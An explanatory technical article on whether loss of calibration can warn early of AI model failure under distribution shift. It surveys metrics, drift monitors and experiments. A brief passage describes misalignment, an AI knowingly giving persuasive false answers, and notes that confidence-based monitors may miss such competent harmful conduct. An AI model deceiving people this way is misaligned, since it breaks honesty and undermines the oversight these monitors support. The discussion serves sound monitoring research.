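# Calibration Loss as an Early Warning of AI Misbehavior Under Distribution Shift

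## What do calibration, distribution shift and misbehavior mean here?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them. Meteorologists have considered calibration when scoring forecasts since the mid-twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea for models that label photographs, estimate disease risk or answer questions. Most of these models can give a confidence score with each answer, and people would like to use that score to decide which answers to trust.

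The number matters most when conditions change. A model is trained on one set of data and may then be used on another, such as records from a different hospital, text with new slang, or images from a camera with a dirty lens. Its answers may get worse, and its operators would like to know before anyone is harmed. Some people think a loss of calibration could serve as an early warning. They may mean that calibration worsens when the data change, or that answers with low confidence are more often wrong. An early warning requires the stronger claim that calibration worsens before the harm happens. Each of these three claims can be true while the others are false.

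### Confidence and calibration

For a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, confidence is usually the probability the model assigns to the label it picks. A language model writes free text, so it has no single obvious measure of confidence. Engineers can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer (token-probability confidence) or ask the model how confident it is (stated confidence). In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that the two are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

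Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Calibration is perfect when

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it doesn't apply to a single answer. It also depends on the population of inputs. The same model, unchanged, can be calibrated on one hospital's patients and badly miscalibrated on another's.

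The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the distances between them, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, so figures from studies with different bins are not directly comparable. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that ECE also does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, because the absolute value removes the sign. This second limitation matters more for anyone who wants a warning.

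The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, with the sign kept, so a positive gap means the model is right less often than its confidence implies. Medical statisticians make the same comparison between average predicted risk and the observed rate of disease, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call "mean calibration". The gap can miss miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers at confidence 0.90 and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half at 0.60 and gets 70% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the gap is zero, but the ECE is 0.10.

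An older measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, with $y_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A right answer at confidence 0.7 costs 0.09 and a wrong one costs 0.49. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes them out. With $\pi(p)$ for the true share of right answers at confidence $p$, and $\bar{\pi}$ for overall accuracy,

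$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E[(p-\pi(p))^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{E[(\pi(p)-\bar{\pi})^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{\pi}(1-\bar{\pi})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term of the Brier score measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution lowers the score when answers are sorted into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and peaks when the model is right half the time. A rising Brier score is therefore weak evidence of lost calibration, because if a task gets harder and confidence falls exactly as much as accuracy, reliability stays at zero while the total score can still rise.

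An advantage of the Brier score over ECE is that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their honest best estimates. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can reach perfect calibration by returning the same overall frequencies for every input, even though such predictions don't help anyone make decisions.

### Calibration is not discrimination

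A model that always gives confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In medical papers, AUROC instead measures how well a score ranks patients who have a disease above patients who do not.

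AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model is right half the time, and gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its AUROC is 1, but its overconfidence gap is almost 0.49. A user who took the scores at face value would catch none of the errors, though one who learned where to put the cut-off could catch them all.

The difference has consequences in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models that predict ten-year risk of heart disease, on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, despite its slightly better ranking. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 that QRISK2-2011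 would select.

Even specialists confuse calibration with discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors with low confidence, and they attribute the difference to calibration. Strictly, the difference is in discrimination, because a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 0.90 confidence is also perfectly calibrated but doesn't flag any of its errors.

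### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct answer, their joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)P(x) = P(x \mid y)P(y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

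Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where the right label for a cat is still "cat". A model that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ exactly would stay calibrated on any mixture of photographs and cartoons, but real models learn it well only where they had plenty of training examples.

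Under **label shift**, the answers become more or less common, but each answer still produces the same kinds of input. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness causes the same symptoms as before. To see the effect on calibration, suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain cough. When 5% of a clinic's visitors are sick, a visitor with the cough has a 30% chance of being sick. When the outbreak raises the share to 20%, the chance is 67%. If a model still reports 30%, its estimate is now far too low, although it was right before the outbreak.

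But it still ranks sick people above healthy people as well as it did before. AUROC compares the scores of sick people with those of healthy people, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) develops this invariance into a general theory of such measures. Calibration can therefore fail while discrimination stays the same.

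**Concept drift** occurs when the correct answer for a given input changes. Dive into Deep Learning, which calls it concept shift, gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary by region in the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. In an extreme case, every animal that used to count as a cat now counts as a dog. The pictures look the same as before, so nobody could detect the change from them alone.

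An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training data. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish inputs whose correct label is still among the model's options, such as a blurred or rotated picture, from inputs whose correct label is not, such as a letter shown to a network trained only on digits. Any answer that network gives for a letter is wrong, so accuracy is meaningless and researchers can only check whether confidence drops.

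### Wrong answers and harmful conduct

"Misbehavior" here means incorrect output or harmful conduct. Output is incorrect when it differs from the right answer, as when a system misses a tumor or misreads a digit. Conduct is harmful when it hurts someone or goes against what the people responsible for the system wanted. Either can occur without the other, since a wrong answer to a quiz question usually harms nobody and working instructions for making a poison may contain no errors.

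*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a further distinction between mistakes and misalignment. A mistake occurs when an AI system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving persuasive answers that it knows to be false. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include a bias that training has instilled.

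Confidence is an estimate of the chance of being right, so it is a natural way to detect mistakes that come from ignorance. There is no obvious reason for it to drop when a system does harm competently. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may predict the consequences of an action accurately and still act against human preferences, and that a model that behaves as its developers intended may be overconfident in wrong answers. Most calibration studies compare answers with an answer key, so they measure only incorrect output. Their results do not carry over to harmful conduct without further evidence.

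### One model, three changes

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives every answer the same confidence, 0.90. All answers then fall into one bin, the ECE equals the size of the overconfidence gap, and the AUROC is 0.5 throughout. Conditions then change in one of three ways.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Errors per 1,000 answers | Brier score |
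|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 100 | 0.090 |
| Case A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 300 | 0.210 |
| Case B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 300 | 0.250 |
| Case C | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 100 | 0.095 |

In case A, errors triple but calibration stays perfect, so an alarm based on calibration would never go off. Someone monitoring confidence itself would see it fall from 0.90 to 0.70 and would be right to worry. Ovadia and colleagues say they would like to see roughly this behavior under shift, with confidence falling as accuracy falls.

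Case B has the same 300 errors, but confidence has not changed. Measuring the gap of 0.20 requires the correct answers, because without them the model looks exactly as it did before.

In case C calibration worsens but the model makes no new errors, so the change in calibration is a false alarm as a sign of falling accuracy. The inflated confidence can still do damage, because a rule such as "send anything below 0.95 to a human" now lets every answer through. In practice, calibration can also worsen without a loss of accuracy even when there is no shift. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer image classifier through training and found that, for a stretch, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse. The same can happen to language models during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them towards answers that people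 rate highly.

Calibration loss is therefore neither necessary for more errors (case A) nor sufficient for them (case C). The definition of the gap gives the general relation:

$$\text{error rate} = 1 - \text{mean confidence} + \text{overconfidence gap}.$$

Errors can rise because confidence falls while the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same, because the gap widens while confidence stays the same, or through some mixture of the two. Falling confidence is therefore a reliable measure of rising error only while the model stays roughly calibrated. When a model becomes overconfident, its confidence understates its error rate, so the warning fails when users need it.

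People use a model's confidence because checking its answers is slow. A ten-year prediction of heart disease takes ten years to check. For much of what a deployed model does, nobody supplies the right answer unless the operator pays people to label the data. Confidence is available as soon as the model answers, so a system can act on it immediately. Guo and colleagues mention a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence, and a hospital system that passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

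Measuring calibration with the ECE, the gap or the Brier score requires the correct answers. These answers arrive late, and the measures can't give a warning before then.

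## What would count as an early warning, and how soon could one come?

A warning is early only relative to something else. Writers on calibration use "before" in at least four senses, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Four meanings of "before"

The most modest claim is that a model's low confidence in a particular answer shows up before anyone acts on that answer. For example, a model reads a scan with a confidence of 0.55, and the hospital's software sends the scan to a radiologist. The lead time, the interval between an alarm and the harm it warns of, may be under a second, but that is long enough for the software to redirect the scan. This can work even if calibration hasn't worsened, but it requires good discrimination on the new data, meaning that confidence still tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

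Calibration and useful confidence can differ widely in early-exit networks, which are image classifiers with extra outputs, or exits, partway through. If confidence at an exit is above a threshold, the network stops there and skips the remaining computation. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether better-calibrated exits make better stopping decisions, as many engineers had assumed. They compared ordinary networks, networks with temperature scaling, which divides raw scores by a constant to make confidence more or less extreme, and networks with a small add-on that predicts whether stopping is the right decision. Stopping is right if the current answer is correct or if no later exit would be correct either.

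On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.21 to 0.02, but accuracy at a quarter of the computing budget rose only from 71.4% to 71.9%. The add-on left the ECE at 0.15 but reached 73.3% accuracy. The AUROC of the score used for the stopping decision was a better guide to performance. It was 0.82 for the ordinary network, 0.83 after temperature scaling and 0.86 with the add-on. When Kubaty and colleagues deliberately made a calibrated network overconfident, its trade-off between accuracy and computation improved. An earlier workshop version, *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, points out that common calibration methods can change the order in which a classifier ranks its examples, which may explain part of this. These experiments don't test a warning directly, because their data did not shift.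 But they show that a system that acts on the confidence of each answer can improve while its calibration gets worse.

Confidence can also fall early in a long task. If a robot needs 50 steps and its confidence drops at step 10, an operator may have 40 steps to intervene. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a clean run. It reports the lead time, how often warnings begin in each run, and how long they stay on. The extra figures are needed because an alarm that goes off at the start of every run has a long lead time but can't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Failed runs may also last longer than successful ones, in which case even a random alarm would be more likely to go off during a failed run.

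In another kind of study, researchers blur test images by increasing amounts and check whether calibration gets worse at a milder blur than accuracy does. This shows which failure begins at a lower severity, but calibration loss gives an early warning only if conditions deteriorate gradually. If a hospital replaces its scanner overnight, there is no mild stage in which calibration could get worse first.

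Most operators want a claim about dates, for instance that calibration gets worse in March and accuracy in June. For training, the claim would use steps instead of dates. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that calibration gets worse before accuracy over repeated rounds of training on synthetic data, and suggests that the model becomes more confident in wrong patterns while still giving the right answers slightly higher probability.

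The overconfidence gap can widen before accuracy falls only if confidence rises. If a shift lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged, the gap and the error rate grow by the same amount at the same time. The ECE can also worsen first if some groups of answers become overconfident and others underconfident by amounts that cancel. If someone reports that calibration failed first, but confidence didn't rise and there were no such canceling changes, they probably used a more sensitive threshold for calibration than for accuracy.

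### What a warning has to pass

If expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, both have moved by two percentage points, but ECE has doubled while accuracy has fallen by only about 2% of its value. A graph of relative changes would therefore make calibration appear to collapse first. To compare their timing fairly, the evaluator should fix both thresholds beforehand, for changes of the same practical size, and measure the lead time from the date the harm began.

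A warning also has to not go off when a shift does no damage, which is common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a sensible alarm goes off for harmful shifts but not benign ones, and rarely gives false alarms even if someone checks it continuously. In one experiment they trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it digits with motion blur, digits with a zigzag line across them and digits moved off center. The moved digits arguably look the least damaged to a person, but moving them was the only change that consistently hurt accuracy. An alarm for any change in the images would probably have gone off for all three.

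Continuous checking causes false alarms. An operator who runs a 5% significance test on fresh data every day for a year should expect about 18 of them from a model that never changes. The usual corrections for repeated testing prevent this, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that they also make the test worse at catching real changes. Some monitors tolerate harmless shifts by adapting their threshold to recent data, which keeps false alarms rare, but *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a monitor will also adapt to a slow fault that resembles harmless drift.

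The hardest requirement may be that the warning provide information that a simple count of errors does not. Anyone with the labels needed to measure calibration can also measure accuracy, so a fair comparison uses the same labels for both.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's confidence helps monitoring when labels are scarce. At each step their monitor received one labeled image and fifteen unlabeled ones, while the images slowly became noisier. It used the model's own predictions on the unlabeled images to make its estimate of the model's Brier score more precise, and the labels to correct any bias. The alarm came at about step 760, against 790 for a monitor that used only the labels. A companion experiment tracked plain errors and took its extra predictions from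 a second, larger model. The average error since deployment passed the permitted limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with the extra predictions and 800 without them. The extra predictions helped a little, but both alarms were late. The delay is longer if counted from when the error rate itself rose, because an average over the whole period takes time to catch up.

The case for calibration as an early warning is clearer when a decision depends on the probability itself. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes kidney-injury models whose calibration worsened over nine years while their discrimination stayed stable, so a monitor that tracked only how well they ranked patients by risk would have missed the change.

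### How many labels does an alarm need?

When labels are available, a calibration test can give a warning slightly sooner than an accuracy test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers at confidence 0.95 and half at 0.65, so its accuracy is 80%. After a distribution shift, accuracy drops by 5 points at both confidence levels, while confidence stays the same.

An accuracy test averages a series of ones and zeros, one for each right or wrong answer. A calibration test averages the differences between those ones and zeros and the model's confidence. Both averages move by 5 points, but the second is less noisy. The variance of correctness is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The variance of correctness minus confidence is

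$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.65 \times 0.35) = 0.1375.$$

For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the drop, the usual approximation for the number of labels is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \text{variance}}{(\text{drop})^2}.$$

This gives about 395 labels for the accuracy test and 340 for the calibration test, or 14% fewer. The calibration test needs fewer because the model gave lower confidence to answers that were less likely to be correct, and subtracting its confidence removes that part of the variation. The difference between the two variances, 0.0225, is exactly the variance of the confidence scores. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, both tests need the same number of labels, so even this small advantage of a calibration test depends on the model's ability to discriminate.

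The calibration test can also lose this advantage when a model appropriately lowers its confidence after the change, even if it adjusts only partly. If confidence falls by 2 points, the overconfidence gap is only 3 points, and the calibration test needs about 945 labels to detect it. The accuracy test still needs about 395.

In the extreme case, a calibration test gives no warning at all. Suppose a model remains right 95% of the time at confidence 0.95 and 65% of the time at 0.65, but harder inputs become more common, so the share of answers in the more confident group falls from 50% to 20%. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 71%, which is 90 more errors per 1,000 answers. Mean confidence also falls to 0.71, and the model remains calibrated.

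Problems take longest to detect while they are still mild. By the same formula, detecting a drop of 2.5 points takes four times as many labels as detecting a drop of 5, or about 1,360 for the calibration test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds a similar relation for continuous monitoring, where the expected delay varies inversely with how much the shift raises the model's loss.

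### Why ECE makes a poor alarm

These calculations use the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Most published studies report the ECE, which is worse for this purpose because chance alone raises it.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 labels and sorts the answers into ten groups of 20. Confidence and true accuracy are both about 80% in every group, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A group of 20 rarely contains exactly 16 right answers, though. The observed share misses 80% by about 7 points on average:

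$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.07.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore scores about 0.07 on a small set of labels, compared with about 0.02 on 2,000. A model's ECE can triple from one month to the next just because the operator collected fewer labels.

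The ECE also responds weakly to a real loss of calibration. If accuracy falls to 75% in every group and confidence stays at 80%, the true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.05. The expected ECE on 200 labels rises only from 0.070 to 0.084, and it varies by about 0.02 between samples. The signed gap changes by the full 0.05, with sampling noise of about 0.03.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem under more realistic conditions. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores resembled those of a real image classifier, drew a million samples of 200 answers, and found that the standard ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for monitoring because a well-prepared model starts out that way. Sorting answers into groups of equal size produced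 less bias than sorting them into groups that covered equal ranges of confidence.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't use groups. It fits a correction to the model's confidence on some of the labels, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. The resulting estimate doesn't exceed the true calibration error on average, and it can distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It may understate the error when the fitted correction is poor, but for an alarm, that is often better than overstating it.

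### PITMonitor: betting that calibration will stay the same

Even with a better measure, checking it repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, a calibration monitor that operators can check after every label without inflating the false-alarm rate. It works in four steps.

The monitor first records where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution. Suppose a model predicts a probability distribution for a parcel's delivery time, and it gave a 90% chance that the parcel would arrive sooner than it did. The recorded value is 0.9. Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform (PIT), written $U_t = \hat{F}_t(Y_t)$, where $\hat{F}_t$ is the predicted cumulative distribution and $Y_t$ is the outcome. A calibrated model's values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model produces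 too many values near 0 and 1.

PITMonitor then ranks each new value among all the values so far. If nothing has changed, the newest value is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $t$. With a random number $V_t$ between 0 and 1 to smooth out the steps, the quantity

$$p_t = \frac{R_t - 1 + V_t}{t}$$

is spread evenly between 0 and 1, where $R_t$ is the rank. This is true even for a model with poor calibration, as long as the calibration stays equally poor. PITMonitor therefore tests for changes in calibration and ignores miscalibration that was there from the start.

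The third step is a bet by an imaginary gambler, who divides a stake among 100 equal intervals between 0 and 1 and collects 100 times the amount placed on the interval where $p_t$ lands. When $p_t$ is evenly spread, the game is fair, and no strategy can win on average. The gambler puts more money on the intervals where earlier values landed most often. If calibration changes, the new values start to cluster, and the payout $e_t$ per unit of stake averages more than 1.

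Nobody knows when the change will happen, so the gambler sets aside a small part of the initial money to start a new series of bets at every step $t$, in the amount $1/(t(t+1))$. These amounts add up to 1 over an infinite future. Total winnings follow a simple rule:

$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right).$$

An alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which implies that a gambler who starts with 1 unit in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. The guarantee assumes that the recorded values are independent and follow the same distribution while nothing is wrong. Seasonal data, for example, may violate this assumption.

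This protection slows detection. If calibration changes after 2,500 stable samples, the series of bets starting then has a stake of less than a millionth and must grow about 125-million-fold to set off the alarm by itself. The evidence also fades, because the new values join the pool that later values are ranked against, and the new regime eventually looks normal.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of drift. Each stream had 2,500 samples before the drift began and 2,500 after. An initially well-calibrated neural network made the predictions. The table compares PITMonitor with three general drift detectors, which track signals such as the size of the model's errors.

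| Detector | False alarms before the drift | Mean delay, sudden drift | Mean delay, gradual drift | Mean delay, local drift that expands | Local drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 | 96.2% |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 | 99.1% |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 | 52.5% |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 | 22.0% |

PITMonitor kept false alarms below its guaranteed limit of 5%, and it caught the drift in every stream where it had not already given a false alarm. But ADWIN, which compares recent data with older data over a window of adjustable length, was faster on all three kinds of drift and had fewer false alarms. The gap in speed was largest when the drift began in one region of the inputs and then spread. In that case, ADWIN took 115 samples on average, while PITMonitor took 1,919 out of 2,500, by which time the drift had usually reached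 its last and widest stage.

On this benchmark, an ordinary detector would have warned an operator with the same labels earlier. ADWIN has no false-alarm guarantee for an endless stream, so its false-alarm rate could grow over a longer period. PITMonitor can also detect a model that becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same, which a count of errors would miss. Whether that is worth the longer delay depends on how the operator uses the model's probabilities.

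PITMonitor also doesn't distinguish worse calibration from better, so a model that becomes better calibrated halfway through the stream may set off the same alarm. Farran suggests that operators look at a histogram of the recorded values afterwards to see which way calibration changed.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

Factories have long used CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts to detect small, lasting changes in a production line. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the chart to a model that predicts yes-or-no events. This version is directional because the user decides in advance which kind of miscalibration to look for.

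After each outcome the chart compares two explanations. Under one of them the model's probability $p$ is right. Under the other the true probability is a distorted version of it,

$$g(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\delta$ multiplies the odds and $\gamma$ makes the predictions more extreme (above 1) or less extreme (below 1). A chart with $\delta = 2$ looks for events whose odds are twice what the model predicted. One with $\gamma = 1/2$ looks for overconfidence. The score $W_t$ is the logarithm of how much better the distorted probability explains the outcome, and the chart adds up the scores without ever going below zero:

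$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

With $\delta = 2$ and a prediction of 20%, the score is $+0.51$ if the event happens and $-0.18$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is 20%, the score averages about $-0.04$ and the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the odds have doubled, making the true probability 33%, the score averages about $+0.05$ and the total climbs.

At each step, the software simulates thousands of outcomes from the model's probabilities and sets the alarm limit so that a fixed small share of the simulated totals exceeds it. In tests with a share of 0.5%, false alarms came after 205 to 234 steps on average, close to the expected 200. When Franck and colleagues doubled or halved the odds, or made the true probabilities more or less extreme than the predictions, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps on average. The guarantee is weaker than PITMonitor's because a CUSUM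 chart will eventually give a false alarm, and the user can choose only how often this happens.

They also tried the chart on a network that tells vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained and recalibrated the network without any pictures of birds or planes, then monitored it on 3,500 more pictures of the familiar kinds, and the chart raised no alarm. From picture 3,501 on, half the pictures showed birds or planes. The alarm came at picture 3,533, after about 16 pictures of birds or planes, even though the limit was set to give only one false alarm in 100,000 steps.

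That is fast, but the network was presumably making mistakes on birds and planes from the first one, so the alarm was early only compared with how long the problem might otherwise have lasted. The study also has no chart of plain accuracy for comparison, so it's unclear whether tracking calibration was any better. Detection also depended on the direction each chart tested for. Of the four charts that Franck and colleagues ran on the same pictures, those for higher odds and overconfidence detected the change, while those for lower odds and underconfidence missed it. An operator who doesn't know what will go wrong would have to run several charts at once and accept more false alarms.

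### Has the level changed, or the meaning of the scores?

Even a correct alarm about calibration may call for only a small repair. When mortgage rates fall, more people refinance, and a model that predicts early repayment will be too low across the board. Its scores may still be just as good at showing which borrowers are likely to repay early. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates the two problems. With $\theta$ for the model's score on the log-odds scale and $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability,

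$$P(\text{early repayment}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta\theta).$$

A change in $\alpha$ shifts the general level of risk, which the operator can correct with one number. After a change in $\beta$, a given difference in scores no longer implies the same difference in risk. To test $\beta$ alone, the method treats the month's total as fixed, which removes the general level from the calculation. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers repaid early, for example, the result depends only on whether those 300 were the ones with high scores.

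Xu applied this to American home loans, using January 2016 to August 2025 as the final test period. Xu retrained one model every January and left another frozen. The alarm for the general level went off for both in January 2018, but the main test for a harmful fall in $\beta$ never went off for either. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in $\beta$ and reports its direction, signaled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. A bank that rebuilt its model after every calibration alarm would have responded in the same way to changes that needed quite different responses.

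Discrimination is also noisy. In the data from 2004 to 2015, Xu reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUROC by simulation with $\beta$ held constant, so most of that variation could have come from chance and changes in the mix of loans.

### Waiting for the right answers

All of these monitors measure delay in the number of labels they need, but operators need to know how long that takes. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), labels take several days to arrive for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years for medical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a test of a detector for falling precision in a mental-health model. The detector raised an alarm soon after performance dropped when labels were instant, but with realistic delays of months to years it never did so before the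 simulation ended.

The delay also makes the already small advantage of a calibration test smaller in relative terms. Suppose an operator gets ten labels a day, each a month after the prediction. In the earlier example, the calibration test needs 340 labels, which take 34 days to collect, and the accuracy test needs 395, which take about 40. With the month's wait, the alarms come about 64 and 70 days after the change.

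Operators also often get labels for only some cases. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that drift detectors compute their statistics only on verified cases, and that the results become biased when the model's own decisions determine which cases get verified. A calibration test can have an advantage here. If staff check only the answers at confidence 0.65 in the earlier example, they will measure 65% accuracy and might think the model has deteriorated, but the gap between confidence and accuracy will still correctly be zero. However, they would learn nothing about the answers at 0.95, which people are most likely to act on without checking.

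## Does calibration fail before accuracy when conditions change?

Many researchers have measured calibration and accuracy on the same changing data, but few have recorded which got worse first. Most compare a model before and after a change, or under mild and severe versions of it. Such a comparison can show that calibration got worse while another measure did not. To show that calibration fails first, a study has to follow the model until the other measure fails too.

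### Distorted photographs and new scanners

In a large early test in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories). They distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger, with every method they used to estimate confidence.

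The table shows how expected calibration error (ECE) varied across the distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

| | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
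| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on undistorted images, and it helped less where calibration was worst. On ImageNet it removed 46% of the calibration error at the lower quartile, 29% at the median and 21% at the upper quartile. On a third task, predicting whether people will click on an online advertisement, they simulated shift by replacing more and more of the categorical inputs with random values. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this task, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

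Performance on clean data was also a poor guide to performance on shifted data. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a range of plausible values for each network weight was the least accurate on clean images but had by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones.

These experiments track changes across degrees of distortion, not over time. As distortion increases, the overconfidence gap grows more slowly than the error rate whenever confidence falls. The advertising task came closest to showing that calibration holds up less well than accuracy. Most of the rise in its Brier score came from the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, but the model also got worse at ranking advertisements.

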